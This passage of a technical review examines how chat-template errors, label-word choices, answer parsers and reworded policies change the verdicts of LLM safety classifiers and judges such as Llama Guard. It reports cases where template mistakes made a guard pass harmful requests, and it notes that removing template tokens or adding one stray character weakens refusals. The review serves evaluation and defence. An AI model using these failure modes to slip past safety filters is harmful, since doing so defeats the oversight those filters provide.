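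Templates can also select the wrong role when they infer it from the number of messages. The one in *tokenizer config* selects "Agent" if the number is even and "User" if it is odd, which works when the user speaks first. If a chatbot opens with a greeting, the user asks a question and the chatbot replies, there are three messages, so the template selects "User" and the classifier is told to assess the user's question instead of the reply. A check for repeated roles would not catch this error because the messages alternate correctly.

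### A missing policy or a missing text

Llama Guard's policy is part of the user turn. Other guard models have some of their instructions in a system turn, an opening message that sets the model's task. The template in *chat template.jinja* supplies a system message describing a content moderation analyst and the instructions for the answer. If a serving program replaced it with a generic chat template, the classifier would receive the conversation without these instructions and might reply to the user. This error would at least be noticeable, because the reply would contain no verdict.

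ShieldGemma's template takes the policy as a separate argument. If a developer forgets the argument and the template does not check for it, the classifier may get a prompt that is complete except for the policy.

Losing the category list could affect Llama Guard more than an ordinary formatting error, because Inan and colleagues trained the first version to answer "safe" when the relevant category was missing from the list. A model that had learned this perfectly would call everything safe if the list were empty. Real models are unlikely to do this for every input, and there seems to be no public report of a guard model running with an empty list.

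TensorBlock's *meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-1B* page, which offers a compressed version of the model, gives a prompt template with nothing between the two conversation tags. Anyone who copied it exactly would send the classifier the same prompt every time, whatever the user had written. TensorBlock's page for the larger model, *meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*, leaves space for the user's message in the right place.

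The likely cause is that the 1B model's template expects each message as a list of parts, with the text as one part, and leaves out any message passed as plain text.

### One template inside another

If two programs both apply the template, the text the classifier has to judge is itself a complete moderation prompt. The outer instructions apply to the last User message, which now begins with "Task: Check if there is unsafe content" and contains a list of crimes, the real text and a second set of instructions. The classifier may follow the inner instructions and give the right answer, or it may react to the list of crimes.

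Llama Stack's tests probably contain this error too. In the recordings, the framework builds the whole Llama Guard prompt and sends it as a user message to Ollama's packaged model, which already has its own template. The token counts also suggest duplication. A test on six words ("Violent content refers to media or") used 391 prompt tokens, while one copy of the prompt should take roughly 200. Longer replies add about as many tokens as a single copy of their text would, so only the instructions seem to appear twice.

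The verdict was "safe" here too, which is correct for a harmless sentence fragment. A later test that replays these recordings would treat the doubled prompt as normal. Comparing the assembled prompt with a stored reference would catch the error only if the comparison used the final text that Ollama passes to the model.

### The Llama Guard 2 correction

The best-documented template error involves Meta's repository. In *Given example code results in S1*, MarktHart reported that the example code for Llama Guard 2 wrongly returned S1, the label for violent crimes. Meta reproduced the problem and attributed it to how the example built the input prompt. A second example, in Meta's collection of code, worked correctly.

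Hugging Face's team corrected the template on 19 April, one day after Llama 3's release (Meta, 2024). The correction was probably the change that pcuenq proposed in *template-format* and a colleague merged the same day. That change replaced a single line and had no description.

This comes close to a controlled comparison, since Meta got a false alarm with one way of building the prompt and a correct verdict with another. But it covers only one item, which may have been unusually close to the threshold. MarktHart got the correct "safe" from the faulty code by running the model in float16, a different number format. Changing the number format only affects rounding, so the faulty prompt seems to have left the score near the threshold. Other users who ran the example code that day could have received wrong verdicts on borderline texts but correct ones on clear cases.

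Another user's mistake had a larger effect. In *Seems not working correctly?*, jamie-de reported that requests such as "Tell me how to make bombs" all came back "safe" and that the occasional "unsafe" verdict had an illogical category. jamie-de later attributed this to "user error", saying the template hadn't been applied correctly, but did not explain what the error was. A severe enough template error can evidently make a guard model misjudge even clearly harmful requests.

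### How much variation a guard model tolerates

Someone from Meta gave a more reassuring account when the user dev7halo asked, in *Why do I get results without filling out the prompt?*, why Llama Guard gives good results from a bare question. They replied that the exact training prompt "is likely to give the best results", but that the model would also generalize to variations, or even to the conversation alone.

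dev7halo's experience may not support this. If the user ran the repository's example code, the stored template would have added the full moderation prompt automatically, and the model would never have received a bare question.

The Llama Guard 2 correction and jamie-de's report both fit Meta's advice to use the exact prompt. Meta's claim about variations has some support from Inan and colleagues, who designed the model to accept other category lists and output formats. However, one user found that Llama Guard 2 with a custom list kept returning "safe" for a text that seemed to violate that list (*Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*). This is only one anecdote, and changing the category list changes the policy, which shows little about how the model handles missing or doubled markers.

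In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. As a side test, they removed parts of the chat template and sent chat models harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer. The first three models are the originals, and the last is the Llama model after distillation with its chat template.

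| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 39.8 |
| No start or end tokens | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 | 25.8 |
| No role markers | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 | 24.8 |
| Request only | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 | 39.8 |

All three original models gave more harmful answers when any part of the template was missing, and Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 31 points without role markers. But the distilled Llama became safer when some of its template tokens were missing. Removing more of the template didn't always make a model less safe, since Gemma and Qwen both gave fewer harmful answers with no template than with one that lacked only the role markers.

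Some of these differences may be noise. In a separate test without control tokens, Gemma's rate was 17.8% instead of 14.5%, although the format may have differed slightly. Budathoki and colleagues also removed the start and end tokens together, so the effect of removing only the start token is unknown.

More importantly, these figures measure whether a chat model refuses a request, not whether a classifier labels it correctly. A chat model needs the markers to recognise that it is in a conversation where refusal is appropriate. Llama Guard's task is written out in ordinary text, which remains when the markers are missing, so it could be less sensitive to template errors. It could also be more sensitive, because its developers fine-tuned it on a much narrower range of prompts.

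Two other findings suggest that template errors can affect safety results. Lin, Brown and colleagues found that a stray character in the template weakened refusals in most of the chat models they tested (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2025). Gu and colleagues found that bypassing a served model's template produced garbled output, which guard models often marked as unsafe.

Meta's reply is therefore plausible but largely untested. People rarely report a template error that made no difference, so the public reports would look much as they do now if a guard model handled most variations well but failed badly on a few.

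### The missing experiment

No controlled study of how template errors affect guard models appears to exist, though one would be fairly cheap to run. It would need several guard models with documented formats and a few thousand labelled prompts and replies, including many borderline ones. The first run would use the developer's exact token sequence. Each later run would introduce one error: no start token, two start tokens, no assistant marker, the previous release's markers, "User" in place of "Agent", an empty category list, or the whole template applied twice.

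A researcher would need to repeat every run to measure how much verdicts vary when the template stays the same. webr3, in *inconsistent results*, sent 17 texts to the smallest Llama Guard 3 model 15 times each, and the answers varied for five texts. For four of these, only the category changed, but the model called the fifth, "breaking: earthquake hits San Francisco", safe ten times and unsafe five times. A researcher who ran each prompt only once per template could easily have blamed that difference on the template.

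Recording the logit difference d with each verdict would also help show whether an error moves all scores in one direction, which a new threshold might correct, or scatters them, which a new threshold could not fix. Missing and doubled tokens leave the policy unchanged, so the excess flip rate is a suitable measure for them. A wrong role or an empty category list changes the task, so for those errors the researcher should compare the verdicts with the labels for the intended task and report false negatives and false positives separately.

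With 2,000 items, an excess flip rate of 1% would mean about 20 changed verdicts beyond the noise. At the same rate, a filter that checks a million messages a day would have about 10,000 changed verdicts daily if its traffic resembled the test set. Live traffic probably contains fewer borderline texts, so the real number would be lower.

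## Label words and the program that reads the verdict

Even with a correct template, a verdict can depend on which words stand for "safe" and "unsafe" and on the program that looks for them in the output. A guard model's developer has usually fixed these words in training, but anyone who writes a prompt for an LLM judge has to choose them.

### How a label word affects the score

The score depends on d, the difference between the logits of the two label words. As a rough model, d is the sum of two parts:

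**d = e + b**

Here e is the evidence from the text, and b is an offset, the model's leaning towards one label before it receives any text. Real models don't separate the two this neatly, but the split shows why "safe/unsafe", "yes/no" and "harmful/not_harmful" can give different verdicts on the same text, since each pair has its own offset.

Part of the offset comes from how common the words are. "Not_harmful" hardly occurs outside computer code, so "harmful" probably starts with an advantage. When a text is dangerous, a model may also split its probability among the synonyms "unsafe", "harmful" and "dangerous", but the formula counts only one of them.

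The number of tokens in a label matters because the label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) computes it this way, but some programs read only the first token. Suppose "Unsafe" splits into "Un" and "safe", with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90, while "Safe" is one token with a probability of 0.48. The whole word "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.45 and loses to "Safe", but a program that reads only the first token would compare 0.50 with 0.48 and choose "Unsafe".

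Capital letters and leading spaces can also change a label's token, and a program that looks up the wrong token still gets a number. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* uses lower-case labels to keep each one to a single token, and its software checks this during every run.

### What happens when the labels change

Barrios and Barrios replaced the labels "UNSAFE" and "SAFE" with "YES" and "NO" for two models that judge whether an image makes a user's request dangerous. The switch barely changed AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe case gets a higher score than a random safe one. It went from 0.859 to 0.854 for one model and from 0.860 to 0.868 for the other.

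This suggests that the new words left the evidence e mostly intact, but it doesn't rule out a change in the offset b. Adding the same number to every d leaves AUROC unchanged, however many verdicts flip. In one of their examples, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of "UNSAFE" at 8.5% for a photo taken from above a rail yard and 26.9% for one taken on the track. The model ranked the two scenes correctly, but both scores were below 50%, so the verdict was "SAFE" for both.

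Swapping the answer letters had a much larger effect in another test. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked models to answer "(A)" to flag a text and "(B)" to let it pass. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest, and 33% when the letters were swapped. The drop suggests that much of the flagging came from a preference for the letter A, or for whichever option came first, although Hu describes the model as one that flags almost everything.

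Letter labels may be more fragile than word labels because they mean nothing until the prompt defines them. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Hu counted wrong verdicts and Barrios and Barrios measured ranking.

### A classification head, a word or a reason

A developer who trains a classifier can avoid label words by adding a classification head, a small new layer that outputs one number for each class. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) compares this approach with two formats that use words, all on a 400-million-parameter model. In one format the model generates only "safe" or "unsafe", and in the other it adds a one-sentence reason after the verdict.

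The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of safe prompts labelled correctly and the percentage of unsafe prompts labelled correctly. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. Each figure is the average of 15 training runs, or nine for the models that write reasons.

| Format | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
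| Classification head | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Generated verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Verdict, then a reason | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Switching from a classification head to a generated word changed accuracy by less than one point, which could be due to chance. Adding a reason raised accuracy by 4.0 points with LoRA and 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, though the smaller gain could also be due to chance.

The model writes the reason after the verdict, so the reason cannot influence the verdict when the model is in use. It must help during training, and its content matters, because a fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain. Part of the 4.0-point gain may come from comparing against a poorly tuned model. The LoRA model trained on the verdict alone did 1.7 points better at half the learning rate, and nobody retrained the model with reasons at that rate.

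The verdict of a model trained as a classifier seems to depend little on whether it is read from a label word or a classification head. A model that is only prompted to classify is more sensitive to how its verdict is read, because it hasn't been trained to put its probability on the two label words.

### Confidence and label bias in guard models

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a classifier gives 100 verdicts with 97% confidence and 80 are right, that group's gap is 17 percentage points.

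Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement in 2024. They tested nine guard models and found average errors of 14% to 29% on users' prompts and 11% to 28% on chatbots' replies. They regard anything above 10% as poor.

Newer results show some progress. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, but less reliable confidence for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models. Hu found that all six general models were overconfident and that the dedicated guards were better calibrated, although several guards missed more of the harmful texts that fell outside their documented coverage.

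The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides d by a positive number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85. Hu fitted one T for each general model and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Because T is positive, the sign of d never changes. Temperature scaling can therefore make a biased classifier less confident, but it cannot remove the bias or change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

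Contextual calibration does try to remove it. The idea is to give the classifier an input without content, see which label it favours, and correct every later score for that preference. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a single space as the user's message, and it put the probability of "safe" at 90.5% and "unsafe" at 9.5%. Take a real message that gets 80% "safe" and 20% "unsafe":

1. Divide each probability by the one for the blank message. This gives 0.80 / 0.905 = 0.88 for "safe" and 0.20 / 0.095 = 2.11 for "unsafe".
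2. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The new score for "unsafe" is 2.11 / (0.88 + 2.11) = 0.70.

The verdict changes from safe to unsafe. The method in effect adds 2.25 to d for every message, which is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.095.

The weak point is the assumption that a blank message should score 50%. That makes sense for labels such as "positive" and "negative", but a blank message is safe, so a high probability of "safe" may be the right answer rather than a bias. Liu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that a blank reply should logically count as safe.

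Their results fit this objection. Contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 3's error on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 8.8% to 4.5%, but raised it from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic. Moving every score towards "unsafe" would have roughly this effect. For WildGuard, which rates a blank message 99.5% safe, the method lowered the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict to 0.005 and raised the average error on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%.

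A clearer sign of label bias came when the whole message was the word "unsafe", which is one of the labels but not a harmful request. Llama Guard 3's probability of "safe" fell from 90.5% to 53.1%, and the original Llama Guard's from 75.5% to 18.2%.

### When the program finds no verdict

A program that reads generated text has to do something when the first line is neither "safe" nor "unsafe". webr3's script for the smallest Llama Guard 3 model strips the surrounding white space and the end-of-turn marker, converts the first line to lower case, and checks whether it equals "safe". Anything else counts as unsafe. A different program might make the opposite choice and flag a text only if the first line equals "unsafe". Here is how the two would treat some possible outputs:

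| Output | Unsafe unless it reads "safe" | Safe unless it reads "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe |
| unsafe, then a category | unsafe | unsafe |
| Safe. | unsafe | safe |
| This message is unsafe. | unsafe | safe |
| (nothing) | unsafe | safe |

The two programs disagree on every output that departs from the format, even if only by a full stop. The first program wrongly blocks a text that the model labelled "Safe.", and the second lets through a text that the model labelled unsafe.

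webr3's rule does not explain the inconsistent verdicts on the earthquake headline, though. The printout shows a valid category for each of the five unsafe verdicts, so the model almost certainly generated "unsafe" each time.

Parse failures can be common with a prompted model. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also covers Ministral 3 8B, a general model that was told to answer with one word. One program read the generated word and counted an answer with neither label as wrong. Another used the same prompt but compared the logits of the two label words. The second and third columns give balanced accuracy.

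| Test set | Generated word | Label-word logits | Answers with neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 2.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 77.7 | 77.9 | 0.25% |
| ToxicChat | 80.2 | 84.0 | 3.5% |

The difference between the two programs grows with the share of unreadable answers, so parsing probably explains most of it. On ordinary forum posts, 12.1% of the answers named neither label.

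Parse failures can change which classifier looks better. On ToxicChat, when parse failures counted as errors, Ministral wrongly flagged 6.9% of the harmless prompts. The best of the small trained classifiers flagged 4.4% at a threshold where it caught the same share of toxic prompts as Ministral did. With parse failures excluded and the threshold matched again, Ministral flagged 3.9% and the small classifier flagged 6.4%.

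The number of mistakes each fallback causes depends on the traffic. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and 2.6% of its answers are unreadable. If the unreadable answers are evenly spread, blocking every message that gets one stops about 23 harmless messages, and allowing them all lets through about three harmful ones. But the unreadable answers may come mostly from harmful messages, in which case blocking would stop far fewer harmless messages and allowing would let through far more harmful ones.

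### Gemini 3 Flash's malformed answers

Parse failures can also inflate a measured flip rate. Weng and colleagues asked their judges for a verdict and a short rationale in JSON, and retried up to twice if they could not extract a verdict. Of their four main judges, only Google's Gemini 3 Flash had parse failures, and it had them often.

The study started with 300 agent trajectories and dropped 55 because Gemini's answers under the original policy could not be parsed. Each of the remaining 245 was paired with three equivalent rewrites of the policy, which gave 735 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. In 153 of these pairs, the answer to the rewritten prompt was malformed.

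On the 582 readable pairs, the excess flip rate was 7.6%. If each malformed pair counts as a flip, it is 26.6%. The repeat noise of 1.1% connects the two figures:

- About 8.7% of the readable pairs flipped before the noise was subtracted, which is about 51 pairs.
- Adding the 153 malformed pairs gives 204 flips out of 735, or 27.7%.
- Subtracting the noise of 1.1% leaves 26.6%.

Weng and colleagues call the higher figure a worst case, but it leaves out the 55 dropped trajectories. Counting the 165 pairs from those trajectories as flips too would raise the figure to about 40%.

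However, 26.6% is probably much too high an estimate of the effect of rewriting. Gemini also gave malformed answers under the original policy, so the rewrites can't be the only cause. The 1.1% noise figure comes only from trajectories with readable answers. A fair comparison would count malformed answers on repeats of the original prompt as noise, just as it counts malformed answers on the rewrites as flips. If malformed answers were equally common in both cases, most of the increase from 7.6% would disappear.

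In a working filter, the number of flips would also depend on how the filter treats malformed answers. If it counts them as unsafe, as webr3's script does, a malformed answer changes the verdict only when the original verdict was safe. If the original verdict were safe in half the malformed pairs, the excess flip rate would be about 16%.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of answer matching?

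*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from crude ways of reading answers. If a template leads a model to write "the second option", a program that looks for "B" records an error the model didn't make.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates differ in their instructions, how they ask for an answer and whether options have letters or numbers. The researchers scored the results with the usual methods, which compare the probabilities of the answer options or extract an answer by fixed rules. They also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it decide whether the response was correct.

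With the usual scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was only 0.5 points when the LLM judge scored the answers.

The ranking of models became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order.

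| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A better program can work as well as a judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the usual scoring already recognises equivalent expressions, and both it and the judge gave a correlation of 0.96 across all seven models.

This is good evidence that the methods used to read models' answers exaggerated some earlier results. Those probably include parts of the separator and format experiments, where the best format could depend on whether the evaluator used probabilities or generated text. But the correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.50, so a good deal of instability remains.

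The human check also weakens the conclusion. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness stayed the same across all templates for 73% of the questions overall, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues describe these rates as high, but for the other 27% of questions overall, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even with people marking the answers. Average accuracy can hide such changes, and in a safety classifier each one could be a flipped verdict.

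### Does the parser count as part of the filter?

One reply to Hua and colleagues is that a deployed filter includes its parser. If the filter blocks a message whenever it can't read the model's answer, it will block a harmless message even when that answer amounted to "safe". Weng and colleagues similarly argue that a judge is less reliable if it can't reliably return a readable verdict. They add that the two benchmarks from which they took their trajectories also ask for a format in the prompt and parse the text.

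The reply is right about a particular filter with a particular parser, but it doesn't justify applying a failure rate from a researcher's parser to someone else's filter. Ministral's unreadable answers disappeared when the program read logits instead of text, with the same model and prompt. Weng and colleagues chose not to use the providers' settings for enforcing an output format because support differs between providers. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted the JSON setting but returned ordinary prose. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems increasingly enforce a format, so Gemini's 153 failures may be a poor guide to how a filter that does so successfully would perform.

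Hua and colleagues' remedy doesn't carry over to a filter either, because a filter has no equivalent of the correct answer their judge was given and only had to match. A second model could still interpret an unclear verdict, but it would add cost and delay.

Parse failures should therefore count as failures of the system, under the fallback the operator actually uses, but not as evidence that the model classifies the text differently. The distinction matters because an engineer may be able to fix a parser in minutes, while correcting a label bias requires at least a new threshold.

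Parsing can't explain all of the sensitivity either. Only two of the 8,388 outputs in Hu's benchmark were unreadable, yet swapping two letters changed most of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts on harmless XSTest prompts. In Weng and colleagues' main tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 always returned a readable verdict, but equivalent rewrites of the policy still changed its verdicts more often than noise alone would.

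## The same instructions or policy in different words

A judge prompt can run to hundreds of words, and two people who agree on the rules will rarely choose the same ones. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much the wording affects safety verdicts. One compared benchmark scores after the instructions around a fixed definition of harm were reworded. The other counted how many verdicts changed when the policy itself was reworded.

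### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six chat models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled every response as harmful or not harmful under 12 different prompts. All 12 used the same definition, which counted a response as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour, and as not harmful if it refused, redirected the user or stayed general.

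The prompts differed in two planned ways. Half asked the judge to split the response into claims and check each one, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Half also gave the judge a persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator, with both kinds of assessment represented. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, meant to differ only in wording. For example, one prompt without a persona began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition." Another began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level." The judge labelled 21.1% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful with the first prompt and 35.1% with the second.

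The table shows the percentage of each model's responses that the judge labelled harmful. The last column gives the largest range among three versions of the same combination.

| Model being judged | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range | Range from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
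| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across the prompts, partly because the judge found few of its responses harmful under any wording. Its highest rate was still more than 1.5 times its lowest.

Rewording mattered more than Zhang's two planned differences, which changed the average rate by two to three percentage points. The effect was larger for DeepSeek V3, whose rate was about 30% with overall assessments and 23% with claim-by-claim assessments.

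It is less clear which words made the difference. The third version gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations, averaging 36%, compared with 24% and 19% for the first two. Zhang suggests that phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist" made the judge stricter, but only two of the four third versions contain that persona, and the rate rose just as clearly in the other two. The paper prints the system prompts but only describes the user messages that followed, so the cause may be in those messages.

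### Copyright and the rankings

Most of the variation probably came from copyright requests. The share of copyright responses that the judge labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Harassment did not vary, but the judge never found a harmful response in that category, so this may be weak evidence of robustness. Cybercrime is a better comparison because its average rate of 15.0% was close to copyright's 17.5%, yet its rate varied by only 3.5 points.

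Zhang attributes this to people disagreeing about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. The definition of harm may also fit poorly, since "actionable information" describes instructions for a crime much better than a page from a novel.

Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a change of 39.6 points there can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate varied by about 12 points. The other 300 requests taken together can't have varied by more than about 3.5 points. These figures are rough because the paper's category rates imply an overall average of 9.4%, while its rates by prompt imply 12.2%. Still, a benchmark without copyright requests would probably have shown a much smaller effect.

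The rankings were mostly stable across the 12 prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between two prompts. Only two pairs of models changed places. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nine prompts, a lower rate with two, and the same rate with one. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places with only one prompt. Zhang also redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and found that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places in 83.6% of the draws. That figure makes the rankings look less stable than they were, because a draw counts as a reversal even if only one of the 12 prompts disagrees with the rest.

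Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. One paper could report 13.3% for DeepSeek V3 using one of these prompts, and another could report 26.6% for GLM-5 using a different one. A reader would conclude that DeepSeek V3 was safer, although GLM-5 had the lower rate under all 12 prompts.

The study has no human labels, so nobody can tell whether DeepSeek V3's true rate is closer to 13% or 38%. Zhang also ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, so it is unknown how much the verdicts vary between identical runs. That variation is unlikely to explain the large ranges, though. If 7% of 400 verdicts flipped at random, with equal probability in either direction, the rate would typically move by only about one percentage point.

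The third limit is that the main results come from a single judge. Zhang ran a second experiment with three judges, but gave each of them different prompts. GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it labelled 14.2% of responses harmful in this experiment, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. GLM-5 received only the third versions of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled about 17% of responses harmful with those versions in the main experiment.

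### Rewriting a policy for agents

Weng and colleagues changed the policy instead of the instructions around it. Under the six rules of their base policy, an AI agent behaves unsafely if it assists with illegal activity, facilitates fraud, gives instructions that enable harm, shares user data without authorization, fails to refuse a clearly unethical request, or takes a consequential action that the user has not verified. The agent trajectories came from ASSEBench and R-Judge, two public benchmarks with human safety labels.

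A language model that was not one of the judges wrote five kinds of rewrite. The examples below are based on the rule against sharing private information without verified authorization.

| Rewrite | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Same meaning |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | Same meaning |
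| Moved exception | Permission to share with authorization comes first, then the prohibition | Same meaning |
| Weaker rule | The agent "should avoid" sharing without a "reasonable indication" of authorization | Changed meaning |
| Reversed framing | A description of safe behaviour comes first, then unsafe behaviour | Changed meaning |

Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on the six points described earlier, such as scope and exceptions. They accepted 97% of the supposedly equivalent rewrites at the first attempt, and the generator redid the rest until they passed. The paper states that every equivalent rewrite in the main test passed this check, but it reports 500 annotated pairs. The test of GPT-5.4-mini alone would involve 1,500 equivalent rewrites if each of its 500 trajectories had its own set, so it is unclear how the annotation covered all of them.

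The annotators may also have accepted some rewordings that change the meaning. The synonym example replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent". A company's unpublished sales figures are confidential but not private in the usual sense, and a manager can authorize the release of a customer's address without the customer's consent. A careful reader could therefore reach different verdicts under the two wordings.

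The next table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed under the three equivalent rewrites. The first column of figures includes repeat noise, and the last four exclude it. GPT-5.6-sol is a much larger OpenAI model that Weng and colleagues added to see whether a more capable judge would do better.

| Judge | Changed, noise included | Repeat noise | Excess, all three | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions |
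|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5 | 6.3 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 |

The combined excess of flips is statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, though Gemini's figures exclude its many malformed answers. Weng and colleagues call moved exceptions the universal weakness and report 9.1% as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite, but changes in sentence structure had a larger effect on Gemini, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, which is the best evidence so far that a judge can be insensitive to the wording of a policy.

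The results for individual judges varied considerably between tests. Weng and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same policy, then with a second policy, and also on a third benchmark, ATBench. The table gives the combined excess flip rate for each test.

| Judge | First test | Later repeat | Second policy | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.1 | −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
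| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about the same result every time. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second. Gemini's rate more than halved in the later repeat with the same policy, perhaps because Google had updated the model or because the first figure was partly due to chance. A single test therefore doesn't show how sensitive a judge is in general.

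### Why repeat noise has to come off

GPT-5.4-mini changed roughly 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each equivalent rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when the same prompt was repeated, so most of those changes would probably have happened without a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash look almost equally unstable until this repeat noise is subtracted, which leaves Gemini with a rate about seven times GPT-5.4-mini's.

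Judges are noisy in other tasks too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's choices differed from its majority choice for that question. Some of this variation came from the order of the answers, which was random, because GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the first.

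Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on 10 of the questions and compared the majority verdicts from 20 runs, which removes much of the noise. The majority changed in 25% of cases, but with two judges and 10 questions, that is only five cases out of 20. The two answers were also deliberately close in quality. Still, the result suggests that wording by itself can affect close decisions.

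The subtraction can also remove too much. Weng and colleagues use the majority of three runs as the reference verdict for each trajectory. Suppose a judge labels a trajectory unsafe in 90% of runs. Two runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but a single run disagrees with the majority of three only about 12% of the time, because a majority is more stable than a single run. If a rewrite had no effect, comparing it with that majority and subtracting the 18% noise would give an excess of about −6 percentage points instead of zero.

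If Weng and colleagues calculated flips in this way, the correction could be too large by up to half the noise. GPT-5.4-mini's true excess could then be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.5%, which would make it about as sensitive as Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6-sol's could be as high as 2.3%. Two results suggest that the correction is too large. On R-Judge, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess of −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero, and there is no obvious reason why rewording a policy should make a judge more consistent than leaving it alone. A separate test in the same paper also found that rewriting had a significant effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

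The noise should still be subtracted, because otherwise every noisy judge would look sensitive to wording. A fairer baseline would compare a fourth run of the original prompt with the majority verdict of the first three.

### Does moving an exception change the meaning?

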